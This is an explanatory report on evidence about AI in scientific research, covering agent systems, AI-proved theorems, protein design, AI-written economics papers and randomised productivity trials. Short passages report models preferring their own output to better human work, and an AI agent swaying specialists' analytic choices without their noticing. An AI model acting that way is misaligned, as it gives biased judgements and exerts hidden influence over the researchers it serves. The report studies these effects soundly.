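Google's Co-Scientist is for questions that no scoring function can settle. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of AI agents that all run on the same language model, Gemini 2.0 in their study, with different instructions. A scientist writes down a research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, such as which experiments the laboratory is able to do. A supervisor agent then divides the work among six others:

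- Generation searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
- Reflection reviews each draft as a journal's referee would, looking for errors and for earlier work that makes the idea less new.
- Proximity groups similar hypotheses and removes duplicates.
- Ranking sets hypotheses against each other in pairs and holds a simulated debate to pick each winner.
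- Evolution combines, simplifies or rewrites the hypotheses that win most.
- Meta-review collects criticisms that keep coming up and passes them to the other agents for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system by which chess players are ranked against each other. Each win raises a hypothesis's rating, and a win over a highly rated opponent raises it more. The ratings imply a chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B:

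chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means a 76% chance of winning. In tests on 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising the longer Co-Scientist ran. But a language model picks the winners, so the higher ratings show only that it tends to pick later hypotheses over earlier ones. For 11 goals, the biologists who had set them ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from a random order.

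The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of bacterial DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Like phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, they travel inside a protein shell with a tail that attaches to the next cell. A given phage tail fits only certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs appear in quite different species. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had found out why but had not yet published the answer. The cf-PICIs make their own shells and use tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter different bacteria. The team gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages to reach more species.

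This was a clever design, because the experimenters knew the correct answer and Co-Scientist could not look it up. The dispute is about how much of the answer it could piece together from published work. In 2023 the same laboratory had published a paper showing that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the team had given Co-Scientist this paper, and that Penadés accepted that all the pieces were already in print in different places. Co-Scientist still had to see that tails from different phages would explain the spread between species. That is a much smaller step than the headlines about years of work in two days suggested, though combining scattered findings is a large part of what scientists do. The laboratory, unlike Co-Scientist, also showed by experiment that the hypothesis is true.

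Nobody knew the answer to the liver-fibrosis question before the test. Fibrosis is the scarring that builds up in a damaged liver. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford asked Co-Scientist which of the proteins that switch genes on and off might be driving the scarring, and which drugs act on them. Experts picked three of its top-ranked suggestions, and Peltz chose two other drugs himself. The laboratory tried all five on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in a dish. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs reduced the scarring without poisoning the cells, and neither of Peltz's did. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States as a cancer treatment, which would make it easier to try in patients.

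Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than an expert. If exactly two of the five work and both sides chose at random, Co-Scientist's three would include both of them 30% of the time. Gottweis and colleagues call the targets new, but a researcher whom New Scientist consulted said the drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, on cancer cells in dishes. The table shows these tests beside the liver results.

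| Test | Tried | Worked |
|---|---|---|
| Liver scarring, Co-Scientist's drugs | 3 | 2 |
| Liver scarring, the expert's drugs | 2 | 0 |
| Leukaemia, drugs that specialists picked from Co-Scientist's top 30 | 5 | 3 |
| Leukaemia, drugs without earlier laboratory evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Leukaemia, drug combinations that reinforced each other in both cell types tested | 7 | 2 |

KIRA6, the drug that worked without earlier evidence, was 18 times more potent against one type of leukaemia cell than against a non-cancerous cell. It was less potent against two of the other three leukaemia types than against the non-cancerous cell, so it might do more harm than good in those types. Binimetinib, the strongest of the five drugs picked by specialists, stopped cancer cells at very low doses, but it had already done little on its own in a trial with patients whose leukaemia had come back or resisted treatment.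 Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that a drug that works in a dish may not work in patients.

Small tests like these can show that a system can produce a hypothesis that survives a first experiment, but not how often it does so or whether its users make more discoveries in a year than they would have without it. Finding that out would require people to test a few hundred ideas, some from AI systems and some from experts, without knowing which are which.

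Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse in San Francisco, handles more of the research cycle. It combines agents that search the literature with one that analyses data, so it can revise its hypotheses after an experiment. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping certain eye cells clear away debris and proposed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs, and Robin analysed the measurements and proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity. Its next list of drugs included ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, which worked better in cell cultures than the earlier candidates.

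People still did all the laboratory work, and nobody knows yet whether ripasudil helps patients with this disease. A system that suggests good experiments is useful, but *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on what researchers may fairly claim from such work, warns that it is easy to describe the result as a broader discovery than the evidence supports.

### Proving theorems

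AI has advanced faster in mathematics, which needs no lab experiments, than in any other field of research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

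Some of the autumn's results settled famous questions. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, such as dividing a network in two, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. On 23 November, as Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was also proved with AI that month.

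One reason for this speed is that a computer can check a proof. In a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The check usually takes seconds or minutes, so an AI system can try thousands of arguments and keep the one that passes, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. AI companies can also train their models on the results of these checks. In the bottleneck formula, AI can speed up almost all of the work on a theorem, including validation.

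People do not have to read the proof to know that it is correct, but they still have to read the definitions and the statement, because the checker cannot verify that the formal theorem matches what its author meant.

If a proof has no formal version that a computer can check, a person has to read all of it. When OpenAI released 722 AI math manuscripts, it warned that results without formal proofs might be wrong (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for a proof checker (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026), which leaves about 400 without it. If a specialist needs a week to check each of these, checking them all would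 take one person almost eight years.

A correct proof may also leave mathematicians with little idea of why the theorem is true. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a stand-in for the real goal, which is understanding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that even the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called its release "the beginning, not the completion". The disagreement is partly about what to count. Mathematics has sped up enormously this year when measured by confirmed theorems, but the gain in mathematicians' understanding is smaller, and nobody has a good way to quantify it.

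### Designing proteins with a general model

Until recently, designing new proteins took specialised models such as RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes to a user's specifications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) describes language models that design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. In one example, described in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), the model was asked for a small protein that sticks to IL-7Rα, a molecule on the surface of immune cells. It first suggested how the two might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore which shapes and amino acids would support that fit.

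The company Onava made 322 of the designs, for five targets, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to the intended target. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese report, lists 18 hits for the immune signal IL-17A and only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and selected which candidates to make, so the 10.9% is a result for GPT-6.2 and those models together.

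The original RFdiffusion paper reported a hit rate of 19% in 2023, and later specialised tools have done better. The comparison is rough because only three of the five targets were the same. One hit in nine is still useful to a laboratory, which can afford a few hundred tests of this kind and may need only one good binder to continue a project.

Redesigning existing proteins went better. GPT-6 models rewrote the target-binding parts of six nanobodies, a small type of antibody, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound to their targets. In another test, 179 of 272 altered pieces of medical antibodies (66%) still bound. These tasks are easier because the starting protein already works.

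OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in computer tests, one of which was to build a stable protein around a given fragment. OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. As oaoage explains, OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised parts of such tests and are still weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, as AlphaFold does. Binding is only an early step towards a drug, which must also avoid affecting other proteins, stay intact in the body and be safe.

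The result matters mostly because a general model came this close without being designed specifically for biology. A biologist can describe what she wants in words, and the same model can read the papers, write the analysis code and discuss the results. A specialised model does only its own step, and somebody has to connect it to the rest of the work.

### Writing a whole paper

In economics, AI systems already produce complete papers. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) examines why these are worse than human papers. It compares 41 recent human papers from two leading journals with 912 papers from APE, a University of Zurich project in which language models choose a public policy question, find and analyse data, and write up the results without human help. In APE's own contest, where a language model compares papers in pairs, the human papers win 83% of the time.

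Li tried to assess the quality of each paper's idea and work separately. For the idea, a language model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, summarized the paper's abstract and introduction in 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two smaller models, GPT-4.1-nano-econ and Econ-30B, which researchers had trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the chance that the idea was exceptional. The estimates averaged 47.1% for human papers and 16.5% for AI papers. For the work, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite read the full papers and scored them out of 5 on criteria such as data, statistical method and writing. Human papers averaged 4.38 and AI papers 3.84.

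To compare the two gaps, Li divided each by the typical spread of scores among papers, which gives 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. His headline figure follows from these:

2.23 / (2.23 + 0.90) = 71%

So by this measure, ideas account for 71% of the gap, but that figure depends on the calculation. Squaring both gaps before adding them, which is closer to how statisticians usually divide up variation, would give 86%. However, Li's execution scores predicted a paper's rank in the APE contest more strongly than his idea scores did, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.22.

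A larger worry is that the two models that rated the ideas were trained mainly on management research. One put 73% of the 41 human papers in its highest class, which is meant for top journals, although only 9 had appeared in one. The human papers had also gone through years of seminars and refereeing, which probably made their introductions better at selling the idea. Nobody had filtered the 912 AI papers in this way. A fairer comparison would use ordinary working papers by economists, most of which never get into the most prestigious journals.

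The study's other results do not depend on the 71%. About 74% of the AI papers used the same method, difference-in-differences, which compares changes in places that adopted a policy with changes in places that did not. Only 24% of the human papers used it. Li suspects that this limits which questions the AI systems study, since they look for ones that suit the method. The AI systems checked whether their results held up under other assumptions about as thoroughly as human authors did, but were much weaker at explaining why a policy had the effect it did. Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. If the two qualities are unrelated, about a quarter of the human papers would be expected to do so.

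Earlier evidence on AI's research ideas is mixed. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked more than 100 researchers in language technology to write or judge ideas. The judges found the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' but somewhat less feasible. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas assigned to them at random. When reviewers saw the finished projects, their scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than their scores for the human ones, perhaps because carrying out an idea can reveal flaws that weren't apparent on paper.

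AI can invent a new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture and still choose dull questions in economics. The reason may be that a proof checker rejects bad mathematical ideas within minutes, so a system can try many of them, whereas in economics the system has to recognise bad ideas by itself.

The APE papers date from April 2026 or earlier, so they predate the strongest models of December. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six fully met the standard on any task. Epoch's test differed from Li's, so it can't show how far the gap in economics has narrowed, but the models seemed to have similar weaknesses in research tasks.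 They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for any system that uses a language model to rank its own ideas.

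## What happens when researchers are given AI by lot?

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, found that in early 2026 users of AI coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than non-users in the same discipline and at the same career stage. But the two groups also differed in other ways. Researchers with typically male names were more than twice as likely to use the agents as those with typically female names, and 39% of economists used them, against 4% of education researchers. Comparing researchers within a discipline and career stage removes some of these differences, but not differences in ambition, funding or skill. Researchers keen enough to learn a new tool in their own time were probably already writing more papers than their colleagues.

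A randomised controlled trial gives an AI tool to people chosen by lot and compares them with people who did not get it. If both groups are large, they start out with about the same mix of ambition, funding and skill, so the tool is the most likely cause of any clear difference that appears later.

### Claude Code for 400 social scientists

The survey was the first step of such a trial. Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers published the main results in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* on 7 December 2026. They tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can write, run and correct the code for a whole data analysis. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, reports that they recruited 1,208 eligible researchers in the United States and Canada, starting in March. The team separately followed the 248 who already used coding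 agents. Of the other 960, 400 got two months of free access, worth about $200, and 560 were the control group.

*클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the fullest account of the design and results. According to the report, the team drew lots by department, so close colleagues ended up in the same group and had less chance to share accounts across groups. The team also registered in advance which outcomes it would analyse, so that it could not pick the most flattering ones afterwards. The table compares two sets of researchers with the control group after six months, adjusted for background and earlier output.

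| Outcome | Given Claude Code by lot | Already using coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more | 24% more |
| Papers posted, submitted or resubmitted | 3.5% more | 27% more |
| Quality of papers | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| Estimated effort behind the papers | +0.05 | +0.24 |

The last two rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how much papers typically differ from each other. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, graded the papers' quality and estimated how much work each would have taken a capable team with the tools available before 2023.

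Among the researchers given Claude Code at random, only the rise in projects is statistically distinguishable from no effect. The 95% confidence interval for papers, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a fall of 6.4% to a rise of 14.5%. That range includes both zero and the 14% rise seen in projects, so papers could have risen by as much as projects did. Headlines that the researchers finished no more papers are therefore a little too strong.

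The trial's best estimate is that AI led to 3.5% more papers, compared with the 27% difference in the right-hand column. Some of that gap may come from practice, since the early adopters had used coding agents for longer and at more stages of their work. But the trial did not assign them their tools, so it cannot separate the benefit of practice from the kind of person who adopts a tool early.

Six months is also short for social science, where an empirical project often takes more than a year to reach a journal. Most of the papers submitted during the trial must have been under way before participants got Claude Code. The trial therefore mostly tested whether the tool sped up existing papers, and any papers from the 14% increase in projects will appear later. Some of those projects may never produce a paper. Claude Code makes it easy to take a first look at a dataset, so researchers may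 be trying ideas that they would not have pursued before.

A longer follow-up would help, although the two groups are becoming more alike. After six months, 46% of the researchers given free access used coding agents regularly, compared with 27% of the control group. Most people in the earlier survey had also already used AI in their research, usually as a chatbot. The trial therefore measures what a free coding agent adds for people who already have chatbots and may soon adopt an agent anyway. The effect of having AI at all could be much larger.

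The number of papers may have risen so little because Claude Code helped most with cleaning data and coding, which fewer researchers saw as an obstacle than getting data or writing. In their latest papers, 34% of researchers with free access had used AI to clean data, against 25% of controls. For analysis and coding, the figures were 42% and 35%, and for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions, 39% and 28%. The groups barely differed in how often they used AI to come up with ideas or design studies. Among researchers without coding agents, 56% said getting data held them back at least moderately, 49% said writing did, and 34% said cleaning data and coding did.

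Of those with free access, 55% said coding had become faster or easier, but only 6% said they had gained time to think or write. 雷峰网's *Anthropic 最新研究：AI 救不起科研？*, a Chinese report, adds that free access raised use by about 0.9 hours a day, and that the team estimated it took about three extra hours a day to produce one more project in six months. That is nearly 400 hours of use over the working days in that period, which is a lot for a project that someone has only started.

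The bottleneck formula predicts a larger gain for people who spend more of their time on code. Free access did raise the number of papers by 23.6% among participants who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial. But the team had not planned this comparison, and a trial with many possible subgroups will usually contain one with an impressive result by chance. Lyttelton and his co-authors also suspect, but did not test, that a command-line tool makes people think of coding, when they could equally ask it to find a dataset or draft a discussion section.

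Anthropic makes the tool, employs Massenkoff and published the results. Wilmers took a paid position at Anthropic during the study while on leave from MIT. 송 reports that MIT's business school paid for the research and that Anthropic supplied only accounts and computing for the analysis, but the recruitment notice by Lyttelton and Wilmers named the Gates Foundation and Anthropic as funders. These ties are a reason for caution, but Anthropic had little to gain from a disappointing result on papers, and the registered plan left less room to adjust the analysis. The project counts are probably a bigger weakness. Participants reported their own numbers, and people who have just received a $200 gift may be a little more generous about what counts as a new project, whereas submitted papers are harder to miscount.

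### Felt speed and measured speed

People can also be wrong about whether AI saves them time at all. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The study followed 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects (software whose code is public) that they knew well. They listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one.

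Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by about 20%. The acceleration factor for their tasks was 0.84, compared with the 1.25 they thought they had experienced.

One reason for the mistake may be that nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer who finishes in three hours with AI has to guess how long the task would have taken without it. Another may be that working with AI feels easier.

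This result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their code unusually well, which left the AI less to contribute. METR tried to update it in August 2025 with ten of the original participants and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original participants now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals still include a slowdown.

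By then the design had a serious problem, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and the lower pay of $50 an hour, down from $150, probably led more of them to refuse. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

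Leaving tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without AI but only two hours each with it. AI cuts her total from 80 hours to 44, an acceleration factor of 1.8. If she keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI makes no difference.

Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR (2026) concluded that the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger.

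Asking people is cheaper and avoids the need for a control group, but it measures how much faster people feel they work, which may differ from how much faster they are. METR warned in a May 2026 survey that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately, so surveys in which scientists say AI saves them hours each week call for some caution. Observational studies of programmers at work are less prone to this problem. One of them, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), found across 718 firms that gains in coding only partly reached finished software.

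The Claude Code trial avoided part of METR's problem because it assigned people rather than tasks and did not ask the control group to give up anything. But it also left the 248 keenest users out of the random draw, so neither trial provides much evidence about the people who rely on AI most.

### Novices in a wet lab

A trial with physical experiments also found that progress on the early steps did not lead to more finished work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into a fully equipped wet lab for 39 four-hour sessions. They gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to the leading language models of mid-2025 as well as the web, while the other 76 had only the web. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

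The main measure was how many people completed a sequence of three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2% of that group), compared with five without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter of what it was without AI to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Results for single tasks were a little more encouraging. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in a dish), 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of the others. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the AI users also succeeded about six days sooner, and that difference was significant. They got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. In an analysis of all the tasks together, devised after seeing the results, the team estimated that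 AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often named the wrong materials for another task. As a result, people with AI sent in their first orders sooner but ordered the right materials about as often as people without it. An experienced biologist would probably catch many of these errors that beginners could not. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any language model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

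Between the second week and the eighth, novices with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's programmers, by contrast, kept their good opinion of AI even though they worked more slowly with it. The novices with AI may have become more sceptical because a failed experiment, such as one in which the cells die, is hard to overlook, whereas a programmer who finishes an hour late still has working code.

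### Trials inside companies

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at Procter & Gamble, a household goods company, in which professionals worked on the company's real product innovation problems. The 2025 version covers 776 participants, and the version published in a journal in 2026 covers 791. The trial randomly assigned each person to work with or without AI, and either alone or with a colleague, which made four groups.

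People who worked alone with AI did as well as pairs without it, so for this task the company could get proposals of the same quality from half as many people. AI also supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have added. Without AI, research staff mostly suggested technical solutions and commercial staff suggested commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it.

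But the trial stopped at proposals, so it cannot show how many would have become working products. A company whose laboratory is already full may gain little from more good proposals, just as the battery company in the first section gained nothing from 400 untested materials. It would gain more if the proposals were better and its staff could tell which ones to pursue. According to the published version, AI mainly improved the ideas, and people's judgement was still valuable for choosing among them.

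People may not exercise that judgement once an AI system has given its opinion. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in working out causes from data to analyse a policy with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue it. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible choices, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would argue for. The specialists did not know this. They went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked later to explain their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

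Both choices were reasonable each time, so the specialists were not wrong to agree. But if many researchers use the same agent, its preferences could decide the same choices in hundreds of studies. The results would then look like independent confirmation even though they shared the same assumptions. This is another way AI could lower λ in the idea production function.

Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested another limit on what companies gain from AI in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026). They worked with 515 young companies in a three-month programme at the business school INSEAD. All of them received AI tools, credits worth about $25,000 and weekly technical training, and the lot decided only which other lessons they had. For an hour a week, 255 companies studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. In one of those firms, a single product manager could keep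 releasing features without an engineering team. The other 260 companies had ordinary lessons on starting a business.

The companies that studied these cases found 2.7 more uses for AI than the control group, an increase of 44%, which implies about nine uses compared with six. They also completed 12% more tasks. The increase was in internal work, such as building products and financial modelling, while tasks that involved outsiders, such as talking to potential customers, did not increase. These companies were 4.7 percentage points more likely to launch a product and 11 points more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high as the control group's.

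That last number probably overstates the gain for a typical company. Revenue gains were concentrated among the most successful firms, and the top 5% of the group that studied the cases is only about 13 companies. The group as a whole also wanted to raise 39.5% less money from investors. This might mean AI had made them more efficient, but one of their lessons was about a company that had used AI to put off raising money, so they may have followed its example.

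Still, both groups had the same tools, which suggests that knowing where to use AI can matter as much as having it. The Claude Code trial suggests something similar, since researchers used the agent mainly for coding but were held back by getting data and writing. Large companies may find such lessons harder to apply. A start-up with five employees can change how it works in a week, while a company with thousands of scientists has approval procedures, separate departments and equipment bought for the old way of working. The start-up trial lasted ten weeks and relied partly on founders' reports, so it is too early to know whether the gains persist.

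### The discredited study of an industrial laboratory

For about half a year, it looked as though someone had run the trial this subject most needs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) claimed that a large, unnamed American company had given 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory an AI tool that proposed recipes for new materials. The company supposedly gave the tool to teams in three waves, in random order, starting in May 2022.

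The paper reported that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at judging which of the AI's suggestions to test. The findings were detailed, plausible and in line with what many economists expected. The paper also followed physical research from idea to prototype, which none of the trials described above does. Economists, journalists and AI companies cited it widely.

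In May 2025 MIT, where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The paper's figures are therefore not evidence of anything, including the less flattering ones, such as the reported drop in job satisfaction among 82% of the scientists. AI may help the best scientists most, and extra discoveries may lead to extra products, but these claims need other evidence. People who formed their views in late 2024 may still believe them without remembering where they read them.

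None of these trials randomly assigned AI to professional scientists in an industrial laboratory and counted how many confirmed materials, drugs or devices they produced. The Claude Code trial involved professional researchers but no physical experiments. Hong and colleagues used a real laboratory, but their participants were beginners. The staff at Procter & Gamble wrote proposals and did not have to build anything.

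One reason is that successes are rare and tests are slow. Suppose the battery company wants to know whether AI chooses better materials than its chemists. One in 50 of the chemists' materials passes the test, and the company hopes AI can raise this to one in 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it would need to test about 1,140 materials from each source. At 100 tests a year, that would take 23 years. A robotic laboratory running 1,000 quick tests a week could do it in less than three weeks, but it would learn only which materials pass the quick test.

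A company could also give AI to whole teams by lot, as the discredited paper described, and count something more common than finished materials, such as samples that reach the next stage of development. Many large companies already introduce new software one department at a time, so choosing the order by lot would add little work. Getting them to publish the results would be harder, because competitors could learn a good deal about what the laboratory is working on from a count of its successes and failures.

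## What do scientists use AI for, and what has it changed in their work?

The trials covered few scientists and short periods, so most evidence on AI in everyday research comes from records of how people use AI tools and from the papers they publish. These sources cover far more people, including chemists and biologists in working laboratories. Their main weakness is that the scientists chose for themselves whether to use AI.

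### Three companies study their own users

In the autumn of 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a study that combined usage records with a survey. Google's study, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), started with the most data, about 15 million anonymised exchanges with Gemini. Many Gemini users are not scientists, so the team used software to remove private and educational use, kept the occupations in which research is common, and then selected the exchanges that fitted a definition of research from the OECD's *Frascati Manual*. The team, which included MIT researchers, also catalogued more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain.

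Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists to whom OpenAI had given free access to ChatGPT. The scientists worked in mathematics, computer science, engineering and the natural sciences, and 251 of them also answered questions about how AI affected their research. At Anthropic, Hermle and colleagues, whose scenarios for faster research were described earlier, classified 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 128,914 of these sessions used the Claude chatbot and related tools and 78,135 used Claude Code. All the sessions came from personal subscriptions, so the study provides little evidence about laboratories that use Claude through a company contract.

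| | Codreanu and colleagues | Liao and colleagues | Hermle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Google, with MIT | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Usage records | scientific exchanges, picked out of about 15 million | over 580,000 messages | 207,049 sessions |
| Whose use | Gemini users in research occupations | 1,819 academics with free access | people with personal subscriptions |
| Survey | 637 researchers | 251 of the same academics | 528 scientists, mostly active AI users in life and health sciences |
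| Most common uses | analysis, coding, preparing manuscripts | reading, writing | data analysis, writing |

Writing is near the top in all three studies, which differ more on data analysis. In OpenAI's study, reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages and writing and communication 27%, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. In Anthropic's study, data analysis came first, with 33.7% of chatbot sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. PyTorchKR puts writing at 32.0% of chatbot sessions.

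Some of this difference probably comes from the categories. Liao and colleagues count coding separately from data analysis, so a biologist's request for a program to plot cell counts could fall into either category. They also average the scientists' individual shares, which gives someone who sent 20 messages as much weight as someone who sent 2,000. Hermle and colleagues count sessions, so heavy users count for more.

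Scientists may also use different tools for different work. In January 2026, OpenAI found that scientists used ChatGPT mostly for writing and communication and least for analysis and calculations, according to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026). A scientist might well draft a paper in ChatGPT and analyse its data in Claude Code, so each company would see only part of her work.

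Surveys that cover every AI tool avoid this problem. In Anthropic's early-2026 survey of social scientists, writing code for data analysis was the most common use. Among those who used AI for research, 97% of people with coding agents and 77% of the others had used it this way. Editing prose came next, and only a third had ever used AI to draft it. But the survey recorded whether people had ever used AI for each purpose, not how often.

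Outsiders can't easily check the companies' figures. To protect privacy, Liao and colleagues looked only at the categories into which software had sorted the messages, so nobody read a sample to check the sorting. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold the data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. Anthropic has let three outside groups design studies of Claude use, although its own staff collected the data for them. The non-profit laboratory Ai2 went further, announcing in *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* that it was releasing the full text of more than 250,000 queries people had typed into its scientific tools.

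### Less use for ideas and data

Hermle and colleagues also asked scientists which activities matter most to their research results. The scientists ranked ideas and hypotheses first and gathering data second, but people used Claude comparatively little for either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) lists each activity's share of Claude sessions alongside the study's estimates of how scientists spend their time.

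| Activity | Share of scientists' time | Share of chatbot sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

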